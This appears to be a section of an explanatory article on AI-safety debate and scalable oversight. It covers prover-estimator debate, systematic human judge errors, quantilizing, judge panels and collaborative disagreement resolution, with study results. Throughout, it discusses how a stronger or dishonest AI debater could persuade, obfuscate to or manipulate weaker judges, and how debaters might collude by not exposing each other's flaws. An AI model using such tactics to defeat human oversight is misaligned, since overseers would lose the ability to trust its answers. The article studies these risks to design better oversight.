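The guarantee is weakest against persuasion, because its standard of truth is human judgment. In the caffeine example, the raters' verdict shows whether Alice predicted their reaction correctly. If she describes a sound study in a way that makes 75% of them see a flaw, her estimate of 75% wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible and leave open whether their results can still hold when the judge is wrong about some questions.

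### Letting the honest debater be uncertain

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now assigns probabilities to those claims instead of having to pick the false one.

In one of their examples of obfuscation, Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob would almost certainly dispute a true one, as with the bridge calculation.

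Under the new protocol, Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the claims, which covers how likely each one is and how they depend on each other. He can reject Alice's conclusion without locating her error by saying that each claim is 99% likely to be true but that they cannot all be true.

The method relies on Bob's estimates being computationally indistinguishable from the truth, meaning that no feasible computation can tell them apart. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, Bob's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims. With 100 claims, these errors add up to at most 0.01. The argument has to be stable enough that errors this small don't change its conclusion.

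Which computations are feasible depends on the debater. If Alice can factor the number and Bob can't, she knows which claim is false and can see that his estimates are wrong. A large gap in computing power could therefore weaken this protection, although a liar gains nothing from a flaw that neither debater can find. The protocol also doesn't make it harder to mislead the judge about the claims that reach it at the end.

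### What a safety case would still have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues drafted one for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). To show that debate rewards the right behavior, they need good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training has explored enough strategies.

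The exploration guarantee matters for unequal debaters because a debater is weak wherever training never led it to a good reply. Two debaters could also settle into not pointing out each other's flaws. One possible check is to estimate how much reward further exploration would bring, but nobody yet knows whether this can provide a guarantee.

Rewarding the right behavior doesn't ensure that the trained system will keep behaving that way. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training during use to correct recurring mistakes, and they claim that this works well enough only in low-stakes settings. When the stakes are high, a strong debater could talk a judge into a single disastrous decision that later training can't undo.

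Good human input may be the hardest of these requirements to meet. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists many possible sources of systematic error in human judges, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Unlike random mistakes, these errors don't average out when more people judge.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes letting the critic overrule some human answers. Alice argues for a statement, and Bob, the critic, tries to refute it. Bob may choose any set of up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only when she has an argument that survives errors on any such set.

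Suppose that ε is 1% and Alice has found one kind of question that people reliably get wrong. If her whole case depends on those questions, Bob can overturn the answers and win. If several other kinds of question also support her case, he may not be able to overturn all the answers. But a weak Bob might not notice that people are getting Alice's questions wrong. A dishonest Bob could use the same power against a true statement that depends on a single human judgment.

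The rule also needs a way of counting questions. Trained debaters may steer toward strange questions that people rarely face. If these make up 0.5% of the questions people ordinarily face, people could get every one wrong and still be wrong on less than 1% overall. Designers could instead count the questions that debaters raise, but would have to assume that people are right about nearly all of those.

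Bob's set of questions would also be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question separately. Designers could test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many, but the copy would need to have worked out in advance which human answers to distrust.

Wei Dai, a reader of the post, asked how to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. He also worried that everything relevant to a narrow question could fit within a tiny fraction of questions, so Bob might be able to overturn all of it. Irving replied that larger teams with more time could sometimes estimate the error rate by finding better answers. Otherwise, designers could raise ε until debate stopped making progress on a task, then lower it a little. He admitted this isn't ideal, because it sets ε by usefulness instead of safety.

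### Limiting how hard the debaters search

Debaters that search harder for winning moves are more likely to find the judge's weaknesses. A quantilizer limits this by ranking its options and choosing at random from the top fraction f, instead of always taking the best one. It chooses any given option at most 1/f times as often as random choice would. If one option in 1,000 fools the judge, a system that always takes the best option will use it every time, while a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% will use it at most 1% of the time.

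Researchers have applied this to a new version of the 2018 image game. They divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. The judge was a small neural network, which they trained on randomly chosen cells and then left unchanged. Alice named a category for the image. In consultancy she chose all four cells to support her answer, while in debate Bob chose two of the four to make her answer look less likely. The three sets of images showed handwritten digits, clothing, and animals and vehicles. Each set came in two versions, one with simple statistical cues removed.

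The main measure was how often Alice named the correct category. She named whichever category she expected the judge to favor, so her accuracy shows whether the game rewarded honesty. In consultancy, her accuracy fell by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points on all six sets as she moved from random cells to the most persuasive ones. In debate, it ended between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher than with random cells. An opponent therefore prevented much of the loss in accuracy that a limit on searching would otherwise have to prevent.

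Neither did much more than prevent harm, though. With random cells, Alice's answer is the category that the judge favors on average over every possible choice of four cells. Equally strong debaters never beat that average by more than 2.9 points. Training the judge on the games themselves removed debate's clear advantage over consultancy. On the digits, when the judge was also told Alice's answer, the best debate format reached 94.1% and consultancy reached 94.4%.

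The researchers also let one debater search harder than the other. A stronger Bob made Alice's answers slightly more accurate on all six sets in two-turn debates, and on five of six in four-turn debates. But the judge's reading of the cells became less accurate when Bob was stronger and more accurate when Alice was. A stronger critic can therefore encourage honest answers while making the evidence harder to read. However, Alice chose her own answer in this game, so the result doesn't show what happens when the stronger debater has to defend a false one.

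For language models, the closest equivalent would be a limit on how many drafts a debater can choose from. An equal limit would have removed one copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo's advantage over another in Khan and colleagues' tournament, but it would not remove the advantage of a model that writes better first drafts. Designers could limit only the stronger debater, but they would have to know which one that was.

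Quantilizing also needs a baseline of random choices that are reasonably informative and honest. Random cells from a picture of a digit meet this condition, but random lines from a book would rarely help anyone answer a question about it.

### Using several judges

A panel can correct mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but it magnifies the mistakes that most judges make. For example, suppose that the truth advantage in the log-odds model is 1, a coin toss assigns sides to two unequal debaters, and three judges read the same debate and vote. Each judge is right with the probability the model gives, and the judges make their mistakes independently.

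| Debater gap | One judge, mean accuracy | Three judges, mean accuracy | One judge, stronger debater dishonest | Three judges, stronger debater dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 82% | 73% | 82% |
| 1 | 69% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 59% | 27% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 52% | 12% | 4% |

A panel of judges helps when the debaters are fairly well matched. At a gap of 2, a strong liar already persuades most judges, so voting makes it more likely to win, and a larger panel would make it more likely still.

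In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues combined the answers of individual human judges into group verdicts. When each judge's vote counted in proportion to confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Neither of these results compares groups with single judges. Individual judges in the pool were right 61.3% of the time after debate, so weighted voting was about four percentage points more accurate than a typical judge, and simple voting about one point more accurate.

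Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve human judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

None of the panel methods significantly improved the group accuracy of AI judges. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with simple voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting. Panels of seven judges did not do significantly better than panels of three. Large gains were difficult because the experimenters told the judges what to believe and gave the majority a false belief in half of the panels, so voting could help those panels only if debate first changed some judges' minds.

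Requiring the AI judges to agree lowered their group accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a correct majority sometimes abandoned the right answer during discussion. In these panels, judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority.

Discussion helped only when the judges were different models with different assigned personas. In diverse panels of seven, the judges' average accuracy was 61.3% before the debate, 58.3% after it, and 64.3% after they discussed it, a net gain of three percentage points. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which of the two helped.

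A jury of different models can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries that graded answers against written criteria, without a debate. None of the juries clearly beat the best single judge on any set of tasks. On 83 answers that a separate grading model had confidently misgraded, the median verdict of three language models matched the wrong grade 82 times. Some of the reference grades may have been wrong, but if they were right, a debater who exploited one of these errors would usually have won the jury's verdict.

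Voudouris, Witte and Akata make the theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests diverse juries as a possible remedy. It also stresses the worst case, in which a debater can choose the false claim the jury is most likely to accept. Carro and colleagues assigned the claims in advance, so they measured average rather than worst-case performance.

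Designers might also select or train judges who recognize manipulation. The detective-story experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* gives this idea little support. The researchers coded whether judges' explanations mentioned a manipulative argument, whether they expressed uncertainty, and what task the judges thought they were doing. None of these was associated with accuracy, though the kind of evidence a judge relied on was.

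### Replacing debate with joint problem-solving

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* removes the contest between debaters. Two AI advisers start with different answers, but neither has to defend its own. On each turn, they identify the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and then the judge gives a verdict.

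The experimenters used difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two advisers had disagreed and one was right. The more accurate adviser in each pair was right about 65% of the time and the other about 35%. The advisers therefore differed in knowledge, but the experimenters did not measure whether the more accurate one also argued better. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker than either adviser. The table shows average accuracy.

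| Advisers | Better adviser alone | Two separate cases | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Overall | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Debate did worst, behind showing the judge two separate cases. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points overall. Always trusting the better adviser would have done slightly better still, and a designer might be able to identify that adviser from earlier tests.

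Whether disagreement resolution did better than debate depended on the judge. In a comparison that used only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, it did 6.3 points better than debate when the judges were the weakest group, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with the two stronger groups. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn from watching the advisers argue.

A simple calculation shows when the method should help a very weak judge. Let P_T be the chance that the advisers agree on the truth, P_F the chance that they agree on a falsehood, and P_D the chance that they never agree. A judge who accepts any agreement and otherwise guesses between the two answers is right with probability

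P_T + P_D/2.

The same judge would be right half the time in an ordinary debate, so disagreement resolution is better exactly when P_T is greater than P_F. This condition does not depend on the judge's ability.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the advisers' shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, that answer was wrong in roughly four in ten of those cases. The judge had little chance of catching these mistakes, because no one was left to argue for the correct answer.

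Persuasion still matters in this format, but the advisers persuade each other instead of the judge. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its recorded decisions and Claude Sonnet 4 in 46%, so GPT-4o was much easier to persuade, whether the new answer was right or wrong. The method assumes that both advisers follow their instructions and reason reliably, and the researchers acknowledge that a dishonest model would defeat it as easily as it would defeat debate. A strong liar could talk a weaker honest adviser out of the right answer, and the judge would see only that they agreed.
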